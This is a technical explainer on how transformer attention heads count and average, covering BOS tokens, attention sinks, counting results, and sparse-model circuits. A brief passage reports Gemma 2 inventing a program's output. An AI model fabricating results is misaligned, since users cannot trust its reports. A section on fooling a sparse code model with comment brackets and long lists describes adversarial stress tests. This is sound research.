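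*Positional kernels of attention heads*, a shorter account of this work, reports that about 100 neurons passed a test for strong responses to surrounding words. Most of them seem to detect a topic or style. Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "programme" and "BBC" raise its input, while "favor", "program" and "mom" lower it. This neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so a search limited to neurons active on that text would have missed it.

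Gibson tested the approximation on 1,000 random texts by comparing the six heads' predicted contribution to each neuron with their true contribution. The median correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variation unexplained. These figures do not measure how well the method predicts a neuron's full activity, which also depends on the other six heads and the current word.

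The errors were larger in texts with unusual proportions of function words. On a passage from the Bible, the method consistently underestimated the input to a neuron that responds to religious text. Gibson suggests calibrating on text from the domain being studied, such as a program for code, or grouping texts by their denominators and calibrating each group separately.

### Telling which kind of head it is

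The "twitter" and "games" examples come from heads 0 and 10, two of the six heads that Gibson approximates with constant denominators. The results can be compatible because Gibson's measurements use "the" as the destination word. The content factors depend on the destination word, so a head can treat most source words similarly when the destination is "the" but strongly favour "twitter" when it is "com". Head 10 also tends to favour earlier copies of the current word, so repeated mentions of "games" would enlarge the denominator at "games" but have much less effect at "the".

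An analyst should therefore measure the denominator for several destination words, including any that matter to the behaviour under study. The split into position and content also gives a rough test for individual distractors. Suppose a word occupies a position with 2% of the positional weight. Its content factor would have to be about 50 times the average, a score advantage of about 3.9, to double the denominator and so halve the weights of all the other words. If its advantage is much smaller, it is reasonable to treat the denominator as constant for that word, unless the text contains many copies of it or the feature is close to its threshold.

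A close match to a head's usual attention pattern is weaker evidence. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, asked a language model to write Python programs that reproduce attention patterns directly from text. They measured each program's overlap with the real pattern by adding the smaller of the two weights at every position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. The best programs for GPT-2 averaged 69% overlap, and heads in earlier layers were generally harder to match.

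Replacing real attention patterns with the programs' output is a stronger test than measuring overlap alone. In the best case, doing this for a quarter of a model's heads raised perplexity by 16% on average. But a program that works well on most texts can still miss a distractor that appears in only a few. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for a different head, so a good match doesn't show why a head attends where it does.

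The answer may also differ between features of the same head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles. A head could give one neuron a stable summary of the topic and also carry a feature that a single word can switch off.

Gibson's split is harder to apply to models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama and Qwen. These models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a head might give one word more weight than another at some distances and less at others. The denominator could still be stable in such a head, but a word's content factor might not be the same everywhere in the text.

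## Counting repeated tokens by averaging

If each A has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, a head that averages uniformly outputs the fraction of tokens that are A's. Three A's in ten tokens and thirty in a hundred both give 0.3, so later layers cannot recover the count from this output alone.

Unequal scores do not remove the problem. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that duplicating a text does not change the output of an attention layer without positional information. Each copy of a token gets half the original weight, so the two copies together contribute as much as the original did. The correct count doubles, so the layer must be wrong about at least one of the two texts.

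If all texts have the same length, a model can multiply the frequency by that length to get the count. Otherwise it needs some other reference, such as a token that occurs exactly once in every text.

### Recovering the count from BOS

The BOS token can serve as this reference. Suppose a head gives the same high score to BOS and to all $c$ copies of A, and a much lower score to everything else. These $c + 1$ tokens share nearly all the attention equally, so the weight on BOS is about $1/(c+1)$. If BOS has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, the head outputs this weight, $w$, and a later layer can calculate the count as $1/w - 1$.

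The other tokens still receive a little weight, which makes the count come out too high. If BOS and the A's outscore them by $g$, each of them adds $e^{-g}$ to the result:

| Text | Fraction of A's | Recovered count, $g = 5$ | Recovered count, $g = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A's in 10 tokens | 0.30 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| 30 A's in 100 tokens | 0.30 | 30.47 | 30.00 |
| 3 A's in 100 tokens | 0.03 | 3.65 | 3.00 |

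With a lead of 5, the last result incorrectly rounds to 4. The lead has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, as it does for a head that must keep most of its weight on a maximum.

The number of A's can affect this head's output only through the softmax denominator, because BOS has the same value in every text and the A's have a value of zero. If an analyst freezes the attention pattern computed on a text with three A's, the head outputs 0.25 however many A's the text then contains.

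The same trick can recover any softmax denominator. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) append a token whose score is always 0, so its exponential is 1. If the other tokens' exponentials add up to $S$, the extra token has a weight of $1/(1+S)$. The rest of the head's output is $Y/(1+S)$, where $Y$ is the sum of the values multiplied by their exponentials. Dividing the second by the first gives $Y$, so the model can recover a sum even though the head only averages. The model has to divide separately for each head, but standard transformers add the heads' outputs together before the MLP. Saha and colleagues therefore note that the trick does not, in general, let standard transformers imitate unnormalized attention.

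### Two strategies for the histogram task

In the histogram task, a model must replace each token in a list with the number of times that token occurs. For A, B, D, D, B, B the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer models without position information on lists of ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32. They trained five models for each combination of embedding size (the size of the token vectors) and number of hidden neurons in the MLP.

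The models also differed in how the layer mixes tokens. Some used ordinary attention, and others used attention scores directly as weights, without softmax. A third group used a learned table of weights that was the same for every list. Some of the attention models also had a BOS token.

Behrens and colleagues identified two strategies. In relation-based counting, the attention layer compares the current token with all the others and writes the result along a single direction, which one hidden neuron can read. In inventory-based counting, the attention layer only mixes the tokens, and the MLP needs a hidden neuron for each token in the vocabulary.

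In the inventory strategy with orthogonal embeddings, uniform averaging produces a vector whose component along each token's direction is that token's frequency. The residual stream also contains the current token's embedding, which adds 1 along its direction. Each hidden neuron takes the component along one token's direction, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. Only the current token's neuron stays active, and its activation equals the token's frequency. Every list has ten tokens, so the frequency determines the count.

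The table shows which strategy suits each design, with sizes that are enough to solve the task perfectly in theory:

| Mixing | Softmax | BOS | Strategy | Hidden neurons | Embedding size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | With or without | No | Inventory | 32 | 29 |
| Attention scores | No | With or without | Relation | 1 | 30 |
| Attention scores | Yes | No | Inventory | 32 | 8 |
| Attention scores | Yes | Yes | Relation | 1 | 8 |

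The sizes of 29 and 30 assume that the embeddings are spread out as evenly as possible, and Behrens and colleagues could not construct such embeddings by hand. With 32 or more dimensions, this assumption is unnecessary because all 32 tokens can have perpendicular embeddings.

Adding softmax to attention without BOS raises the number of hidden neurons needed from 1 to 32. Without softmax, each matching token can add a fixed amount along a shared direction, so the count can be read from the total. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, so the total along a direction that all the tokens share is always the same. Consistent with this, trained models with softmax but no BOS did poorly with one hidden neuron and came close to 100% accuracy only when they had about as many neurons as tokens.

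BOS solves this because it contributes to the softmax denominator without being one of the tokens to count. In the construction by Behrens and colleagues, BOS's embedding is the sum of all the other embeddings, so it matches every token equally well. Matching tokens and BOS get a score of 1, and all the others get 0. For a token that occurs $k$ times in a list of $L$, the weight on BOS is

$$a = \frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + (L-k)}$$

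With $L = 10$, the weight is 0.188 for one occurrence, 0.152 for three and 0.128 for five. The attention scores are too close together for the weight to equal $1/(k+1)$, but it still falls with each additional copy. Because the list length is fixed, each weight corresponds to exactly one count.

A trained model with BOS, softmax and only two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy in a similar way. The weight on BOS depended on how often the current token occurred. When Behrens and colleagues fed the MLP artificial mixtures of embeddings, the predicted count changed with BOS's share and depended little on the other tokens in the mixture. Unlike the construction, the trained model gave matching tokens lower attention weights than different ones. This works equally well in a list of fixed length, because the number of different tokens also determines the number of matching ones.

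Models with the same design can learn different strategies. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a one-layer softmax transformer with position information on lists of 15 tokens. They held some parameters at zero so that attention could depend only on the tokens' positions in the first version and only on their identities in the second. The first learned to average almost uniformly, and the second learned to attend more to identical tokens. Both exceeded 99.8% accuracy. They then freed the parameters, changed them slightly and continued training, and each model kept its strategy.

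An analyst could not distinguish these two models by accuracy alone, but freezing their attention patterns would affect them very differently. The averaging model's weights barely depend on the list, so a pattern from one list would work for another. In the other model, a frozen pattern would keep directing attention to the positions that held matching tokens in the original list.

### When embeddings overlap

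A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its embedding size, so its embeddings cannot all be at right angles. As a result, some tokens are counted slightly as copies of others. Yehudai and colleagues studied how this affects a simpler task, counting how many times the last token of a text appears in that text.

If the embedding size $d$ is at least as large as the vocabulary, uniform averaging and an MLP solve the task with the inventory strategy. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as $d$, at least two unit-length embeddings must overlap by $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ or more. For $d = 64$ this is about 0.09, so 50 copies of one token could shift the count of the other by more than 4.

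Softmax can suppress these errors by comparing tokens before it averages them. Suppose two tokens overlap by 0.1, and the head multiplies overlaps by 10 to get its scores. An exact match scores 10 and the other token scores 1, so the other token gets only $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, times the weight of an exact match. This is why softmax reduces the embedding size in the table above from about 30 to 8. Behrens and colleagues also built a version by hand that needs only 4 dimensions, but it requires extremely precise numbers, and none of their trained models learned it.

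Yehudai and colleagues use the same idea in a construction they call CountAttend. The last token attends to all $c$ copies of itself, including its own position, so each copy gets a weight of about $1/c$. The last position carries a special mark, which the head copies in proportion to that weight. The last token thus takes over the role of BOS. To keep the error below half a count in a text of $n$ tokens, an exact match needs a score of about

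$$\frac{\ln(2n)}{1-J}$$

where $J$ is the largest overlap between two different embeddings and a non-matching token scores at most $J$ times as much as a match. With 1,000 tokens, the required score is 8.4 for an overlap of 0.1 and 15.2 for an overlap of 0.5. The embedding size has to grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary.

The MLP must then turn $1/c$ into $c$. Large counts are hard to distinguish in this form because their reciprocals are so close together. For example, 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only 0.0001, while 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17. The CountAttend construction uses four hidden neurons for every possible count, or 40,000 for counts up to 10,000.

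Yehudai and colleagues overestimate how many neurons are needed when they state that the number must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Their MLPs use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so the MLPs approximate a curve with straight segments. A segment that joins the correct outputs for counts $a$ and $b$ is off by at most $(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2$ for counts between them. About $1.4\sqrt{n}$ segments keep the error below one half for counts up to $n$, so counts up to 10,000 need about 140. The models that Behrens and colleagues studied need only one hidden neuron because they have a separate logit for each count. Their output layer only has to determine which range the neuron's activation falls in.

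No design can avoid the overlap problem if the embedding size stays fixed, because as the vocabulary grows, some pair of tokens must have nearly identical embeddings. Suppose two texts end in the same token from such a pair. The first text repeats that token throughout, while the second repeats the other token until the last position. The correct counts for the final token differ by about the length of the text, but the model receives almost the same input. Yehudai and colleagues prove that with fixed limits on the size of the parameters, the error on at least one text approaches half the text's length. Like CountAttend, this result requires the embedding size to grow only logarithmically with the vocabulary, so it doesn't rule out accurate counting in models with hundreds of dimensions.

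Finding the highest count of any token is harder for a single layer. The product of its embedding size, number of heads and bits per number must grow at least in proportion to the vocabulary size or the text length, whichever is smaller. With two layers, the first can count each token and the second can use softmax to pick the largest count, much as the four-number model picks the largest number.

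### How well trained models count

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with embedding sizes of 16, 32 and 64 on texts of 50 to 200 tokens. The error increased with vocabulary size until it matched that of always guessing the average count. Larger embeddings, more layers and more heads delayed this. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp transition where the vocabulary exceeds the embedding size, but they also report that performance declined steadily, which suggests the theoretical threshold is only a rough guide.

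When models trained on texts of 50 tokens were tested on texts of up to 400, the error rose steeply as soon as the texts exceeded 50 tokens. A model that had learned to multiply frequencies by 50 would fail this way. But these models also learn a separate vector for each position, and the untrained vectors beyond position 50 could cause the errors on their own.

They also tested four language models from 2024 with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model had to count how often a given number occurred in a list of 5 to 30 numbers and answer immediately with only the count. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 became much worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic problems, did much better but also made larger errors on longer lists. The lists contained at most eight distinct numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence about large vocabularies.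 Each result comes from only ten lists.

Letting Gemma 2 reason in writing did not prevent the decline. In one case the model wrote a short program to count the 1s in a list and then made up the program's output, answering 10 when the correct count was 11. In another it counted a 2 that was not in the list.

A model that answers a counting question wrongly may still have counted correctly in its attention heads. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B which of two animals appeared more often in a list. A simple linear readout of the model's second layer explained 99.98% of the variation in the count. The readout's direction was almost perpendicular to the directions that the model's final step uses to produce words, and the paper attributes counting failures to this mismatch. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions in a large model are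 usually close to perpendicular, and the many later layers could move the count to a direction that the final step reads.

### Comparisons that do not require a count

Many questions about quantity can be answered from frequencies alone. To decide whether a text contains more A's than B's, a head can average uniformly over all tokens, with a value of 1 for each A, −1 for each B, and 0 for any other token. If there are $a$ A's and $b$ B's among $n$ tokens, the output is $(a-b)/n$. Dividing by $n$ changes the size of this number but not its sign, so the model gets the right answer for any length if its arithmetic is precise enough.

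A single marker token lets a model compare counts with a constant. To test whether the A's outnumber the B's by more than 2, the model can give the marker a value of −2. The output is then $(a - b - 2)/(n+1)$, which is positive exactly when $a - b > 2$.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, show that several layers of uniform averaging can also multiply counts. Suppose a text has three A's, eight B's and an end marker, and the model must decide whether $a^2$ is greater than $b$:

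1. The first layer averages over all 12 tokens. Every position now holds the frequency of A, 3/12, and that of the marker, 1/12.
2. The MLP keeps a copy of 3/12 at the A's and replaces it with 0 everywhere else. It also keeps a copy of 1/12 at the B's only.
3. The second layer averages these copies. Three positions out of 12 hold 3/12, which gives 9/144. Eight positions out of 12 hold 1/12, which gives 8/144.
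4. The model compares 9/144 with 8/144 and answers yes.

Each additional layer can multiply by another count. Sälzer and colleagues prove that uniform averaging without position information can decide every combination of polynomial comparisons between token counts, and nothing else that depends only on the counts. It cannot decide whether the number of A's is even, because the answer changes with every additional A and a polynomial in one count changes sign only a finite number of times. Softmax transformers with position information can represent this rule, but are hard to train on it.

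Sälzer and colleagues also trained softmax transformers to decide whether $b$ is at most $a^k$, for $k$ from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% on texts of up to 500 tokens, the longest in training, and 94 to 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000. The models thus learned something close to the intended rule, but the experiment does not establish that they multiply the way the proof does.

Averaging is more powerful when each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model can then also use their order. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) uses C-RASP, a small programming language, to describe what such transformers can do. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, adds these counts and compares the totals. The conditions can themselves involve counts, as in "the number of B's that have at least one A before them". Checking that brackets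 balance also takes two levels of counting, one inside the other.

Yang and colleagues prove that softmax transformers with a BOS token and no position encoding can recognize exactly the patterns that C-RASP programs can. A transformer needs one layer for each level of nested counting. The proof assumes that the model rounds all numbers to a fixed precision, except the sums inside attention.

To test the prediction about layers, they trained transformers to recognize strings that consist of a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three. According to the theory, a model with $k$ layers can handle $k+2$ blocks but not $k+3$. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

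| Blocks | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 11 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 37 | 100 |

The match was less exact for deeper models. Ten layers should be enough for 12 blocks, but the ten-layer model reached only 62%, so training can fail to find a solution that exists.

C-RASP can only compare sums of counts, so it cannot express Sälzer and colleagues' test of whether $a^2$ exceeds $b$. The two results are compatible because they assume different precision. The multiplication above produces fractions with a denominator of $(n+1)^2$, which take more digits to store as texts get longer. Yang and colleagues allow only a fixed number of digits outside the attention sums. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a 2026 result that, without the exception for attention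 sums, transformers match only C-RASP$_+$, a weaker fragment of C-RASP. For any fixed limit on text length, however, C-RASP$_+$ can express everything that C-RASP can.

Researchers also use C-RASP to predict which rules a transformer will apply correctly to texts longer than those it was trained on. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that if a C-RASP program exists for a task, an idealized learner trained on longer and longer texts is guaranteed to settle on a solution that works at every length. Real training has no such guarantee, as the ten-layer model illustrates.

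### Estimating the next token from frequencies

A frequency can also be more useful than a count for predicting the next token. If "New" has occurred four times in a text, followed three times by "York" and once by "Jersey", a sensible estimate for the next word after "New" is 75% "York" and 25% "Jersey". Estimates based on how often short sequences of words occur are called n-gram statistics.

An induction head could compute these proportions by attending equally to every word that followed an earlier "New". If three of those words were "York" and one was "Jersey", each would get a weight of 1/4, and the head's output would be three parts "York" to one part "Jersey". If the text were twice as long with the same proportions, the output would stay the same, as the prediction requires.

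The model still has to convert the head's output from frequencies to logits, because its final softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. To make "York" three times as likely as "Jersey", their logits must differ by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Their frequencies differ by 0.5, so the model would have to multiply them by 2.2. For frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, it would have to multiply by 2.7. No single multiplier works for every case, although an MLP could learn a better conversion.

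Four examples are also stronger evidence than one, and a frequency does not record how many there were. BOS can supply this information. Suppose BOS gets the same score as each word that followed "New", and its value represents a default prediction that gives "York" a probability of 0.1. After $c$ examples in which "York" had a frequency of $f$, the head's estimate for "York" is

$$\frac{c\,f + 0.1}{c+1}$$

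If "New" has appeared once before and was followed by "York", the estimate is 0.55. After nine such occurrences, it is 0.91. BOS's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/10, so the default affects the estimate less as the number of examples grows.

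## Counting nested brackets in a sparse transformer

An attention head that averages over tokens computes a frequency, which changes as the text gets longer even if the count stays the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes a model that relies on such an average anyway. The model writes Python code and has to close lists correctly. It should output one closing bracket after `values = [5, 3` and two after `values = [ [5, 3`, where the two brackets form a single token in its vocabulary. One head averages over the open brackets in the text so far, and a second head turns that average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

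### Training and pruning

In an ordinary transformer, almost every entry of the residual stream affects almost every neuron, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training "weight-sparse" models, in which most parameters are forced to be zero. ("Weight" here means a parameter, not an attention weight.) After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and kept fewer entries over the first half of training, until their sparsest models had about one nonzero parameter in 1,000. The training data was Python code written by other OpenAI models, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

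Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they are useful mainly as objects of study.

The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and pruned the models separately for each task. Pruning switches off individual nodes by fixing each one at its average value over the training data (mean ablation). A node can be, for example, a neuron, one entry of a head's query, or one entry that a layer writes to the residual stream. An optimizer searches for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

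Averaged over the tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. As a reverse test, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit's nodes from the full model, and performance on the task fell sharply.

### From brackets to a depth signal

The bracket circuit starts with the token for an open bracket, whose embedding writes to three entries of the residual stream. In layer 2, head 125 adds these up in one entry of its value vector, which is therefore large at open brackets and small elsewhere. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are nearly the same everywhere, so all the attention scores are about equal and the head averages uniformly. If the value is 1 at each open bracket and 0 at every other token, $b$ open brackets among $n$ tokens give

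$$D = \frac{b}{n}$$

The head writes this average to entry 1249 of the residual stream.

The signal that Gao and colleagues call nesting depth measures how common opening brackets are. Nothing in the circuit they describe subtracts for closing brackets, so an earlier list that had already closed should raise the signal too. The signal is a reasonable guide to depth only when the lists appear in similar contexts.

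In layer 4, head 80 reads the depth signal into its query. The softmax divides the head's attention between the tokens and an attention sink. The sink here is a number learned for each head, rather than the first token of the text as in many models, and its exponential is added to the softmax denominator. The sink has no value vector, so attention to it adds nothing to the head's output. When the depth signal is high, attention moves from the sink to the tokens, and the head writes to another entry of the residual stream, which makes the double bracket a more likely prediction.

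### How the sink turns softmax into a threshold

Suppose $m$ source tokens have identical keys, so that each gets the same score $x$, and the sink has a score of $s$. The total weight on the tokens is

$$\frac{m\,e^{x}}{m\,e^{x} + e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x + \ln m - s)}}$$

This is the logistic function of $x + \ln m - s$. It crosses one half at the head's threshold, $x = s - \ln m$.

The head needs the sink because the other tokens have identical keys. The depth signal therefore changes all their scores by the same amount, which would leave the attention weights unchanged if the softmax included only those tokens. The sink's score does not depend on the query, so it gives the head a fixed reference for the other scores.

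The threshold also depends on the number of keys. A single token with a score 3 below the sink's gets 5% of the weight, but 20 such tokens together get half.

For illustration, let $x = 200D$ and $s = 18$, and let every token in the text act as an equal key. (These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the rescaling step before each layer.)

| Text | Tokens | Average $D$ | Score $x$ | Weight off the sink | Answer |
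|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 20 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.007 | Single, correct |
| Nested list | 20 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.993 | Double, correct |
| Flat list after a comment containing an open bracket | 20 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.993 | Double, wrong |
| Nested list | 40 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.013 | Single, wrong |
| Nested list | 100 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.0001 | Single, wrong |

The first two rows show why a strong sink makes the decision sharp. The weight off the sink rises from 10% to 90% as the score rises by about 4.4, and here a second bracket raises the score by 10. If the sink's score were only 6, the decision would be much less sharp. The depth signal would have to be multiplied by 40 instead of 200 to keep the same threshold, so the flat list would get a weight of 0.27 and the nested list 0.73.

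Freezing the attention patterns would barely affect head 125, because it averages uniformly, but head 80 receives the depth signal only through its query. If an analyst froze head 80's pattern on a nested list and then switched to a flat one, the head would still promote the double bracket, so the brackets would appear to have no influence through it.

### Two ways to fool the model

The circuit implies that the model should misjudge nesting depth when the number of tokens varies. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over a hundred. A flat list has one open bracket, which gives 0.1 over ten tokens. The short flat list therefore scores higher than the long nested one, and no fixed threshold can classify both correctly.

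In the illustration, the head classifies both kinds of list correctly only in texts of 13 to 27 tokens. The extra keys in a longer text lower the threshold, but not enough. As the text grows from 20 to 100 tokens, the threshold falls from an average of 0.075 to 0.067, while the nested list's average falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

Gao and colleagues call this context dilution. They tested for it by giving the unpruned model nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the model stopped predicting the double bracket and closed them with a single one. The signal in entry 1249 fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.1, and the probability of the right answer fell with it. The signal fell less than the growth of the list alone would produce, perhaps because the code before the list also counts towards the average.

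The other attack adds a bracket in a comment, which Python ignores. Gao and colleagues placed `# Don't get distracted: [` on the line above a flat list. Head 125 does not distinguish a bracket in a comment from one in a list, and the model closed the flat list with a double bracket.

The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so the weakness does not come from sparse training. This does not show that the dense models contain the same circuit, because a head that uses unequal attention scores to find brackets would also fail to pick them out in a long enough text, due to dispersion. Gao and colleagues do not report the same transfer for the comment attack. Such a transfer would be better evidence for a shared mechanism, because dispersion could not explain why an extra bracket makes a flat list look nested.

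### Does a pruned circuit describe the full model?

Pruning looks for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers, but those nodes could compute them differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories. Drori largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several experiments suggested they were misleading.

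In one experiment, Drori pruned a model for a task it had never learned. The original task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the required words to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find, but a method that finds only what a model does should not have found one.

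In the full model, the head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit for the real pronoun task, the same head averaged uniformly over the sentence because pruning had deleted all its query and key nodes. The only value nodes left were active on names, so the average still carried the right information and the circuit gave correct answers.

Other nodes had different roles before and after pruning. For example, one node in a circuit for questions was active only on questions in the pruned model, but its activity in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question.

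Drori also checked whether circuits make the same predictions as the full model on new sentences. The prompts had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the pronoun that followed had to match the gender of the first name. In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on the new sentences.

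Part of the problem came from the rescaling step before the model's output. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and rescaling then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have much more influence than in the full model. Holding the scale at its original values made the circuits much larger. It improved their predictions on new sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits do not meet stricter standards of faithfulness. But they argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it was, since pushing a network into unusual states should usually harm its performance. The nonsense task is a counterexample to this argument, because the optimizer chooses which nodes to remove and can select for the unusual states that help. A comment under Drori's post similarly suggests that a search through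 many important nodes can find deletions whose effects cancel out. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary picks.

The experiments' results do not apply directly to the bracket circuit. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, though another commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. Drori's models were also much smaller, and none of the tests involved brackets. The criticism applies to the pruning method and does not settle whether sparse training is useful.

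Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, describe a related problem in judging whether two models share a circuit. They compared dense and sparse models trained to predict steps in simple proofs. The models' circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule chose between equally scored heads, but far fewer when the choice was random.

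### What holds up for the bracket circuit

Drori's pronoun example shows that pruning can create uniform averaging by deleting queries and keys, so the averaging in head 125 may be a product of pruning. The long-list attack is good evidence against this, because it used the full model and the signal in entry 1249 weakened as the list grew. If the full model attended sharply to open brackets and only the pruned version averaged, a few dozen extra numbers should have had little effect. The result does not establish that the attention is exactly uniform, because any fairly broad pattern would also dilute the signal.

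The evidence for the threshold is less direct, because both attacks change the average and neither changes the sink. A stronger test would be to raise the sink's score in the full model and check whether errors begin at shorter lists, as the formula predicts. Researchers can run this test because the model is public as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

The published circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, is also a simplification. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention entries in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. The layer-3 components mostly repeat the work of layer 2. Replacing their contribution to the depth signal with a multiple of layer 2's raised the model's average loss by 0.0007, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004, which supports treating them as an imperfect copy. Even the simplified circuit's six main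 entries have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

### Explaining one parameter at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single parameters without choosing a task in advance. They set one parameter to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short Python functions to describe those places. To pass, a function must return true at no more than half the positions in the text. Restoring the parameter only where the function returns true must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%.

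They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only descriptions that held up reliably. By this standard they could explain 15% of the nonzero parameters they sampled in a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another small dense model. With only one new sample, the rates were 35%, 17%, 9% and 5%, in the same order, so many apparent explanations depended on the particular text.

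This method would probably miss the bracket circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew their sample from MLP layers, while the circuit's main steps take place in attention heads. Their functions also rarely depended on anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracked a state such as being inside an open string. A parameter that responds to nesting depth could therefore count as unexplained even if its role is simple. Even a successful description only specifies when a parameter matters. It could show that head 80 has an effect at the ends of nested lists without showing that the head compares an average with a sink.

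## Counting characters to place line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The bracket circuit averages over all the text so far, so its signal fades as the text grows. Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this when it counts the characters in a line, because the count restarts at every newline. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model uses this count to break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings.

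One prompt has a line width of 50 characters and ends with the 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a newline with probability 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

The prompt doesn't include the line width, and the model receives tokens without their character lengths. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word it predicts. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicts most newlines correctly by the third line.

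The model stores the character count as a position on a curve in six dimensions of the residual stream. Ten features are each active over a different part of the curve, such as counts from 35 to 55. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the position for 42 characters with the average position for other counts, they could change whether the model predicted a newline.

### How one head counts

Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealized head that could count characters on its own. It gives each of the $j$ tokens since the last newline the same attention weight, $\alpha$, and gives the newline the remaining $1 - \alpha j$. The newline has a value of zero, and every other token has a value proportional to its length, so the output is proportional to the number of characters in the line so far.

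Softmax would normally turn this sum into an average, because each new token enlarges the denominator. To prevent that, the newline's exponentiated score must fall by the amount each new token adds. If each of the $j$ other tokens has an exponentiated score of 1, the newline's must be $1/\alpha - j$, which keeps the denominator at $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the head can count up to 20 tokens.

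The real counting heads in Haiku's first layer (layer 0) also rely on the newline, but each covers only part of the line. Two numbers, $s$ and $r$, describe a head:

1. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, the head attends only to the newline, which acts as an attention sink.
2. Its attention then spreads over later tokens, reaching back at most $r$ tokens, and the newline's weight falls to zero.
3. The OV circuit turns the newline's weight into an estimate. Tokens average about four characters, so full weight on the newline indicates about $4s$ characters, and no weight indicates about $4(s + r)$. Weights in between give intermediate estimates.
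4. The OV circuit also raises the estimate if the head attends to long tokens and lowers it if they are short.

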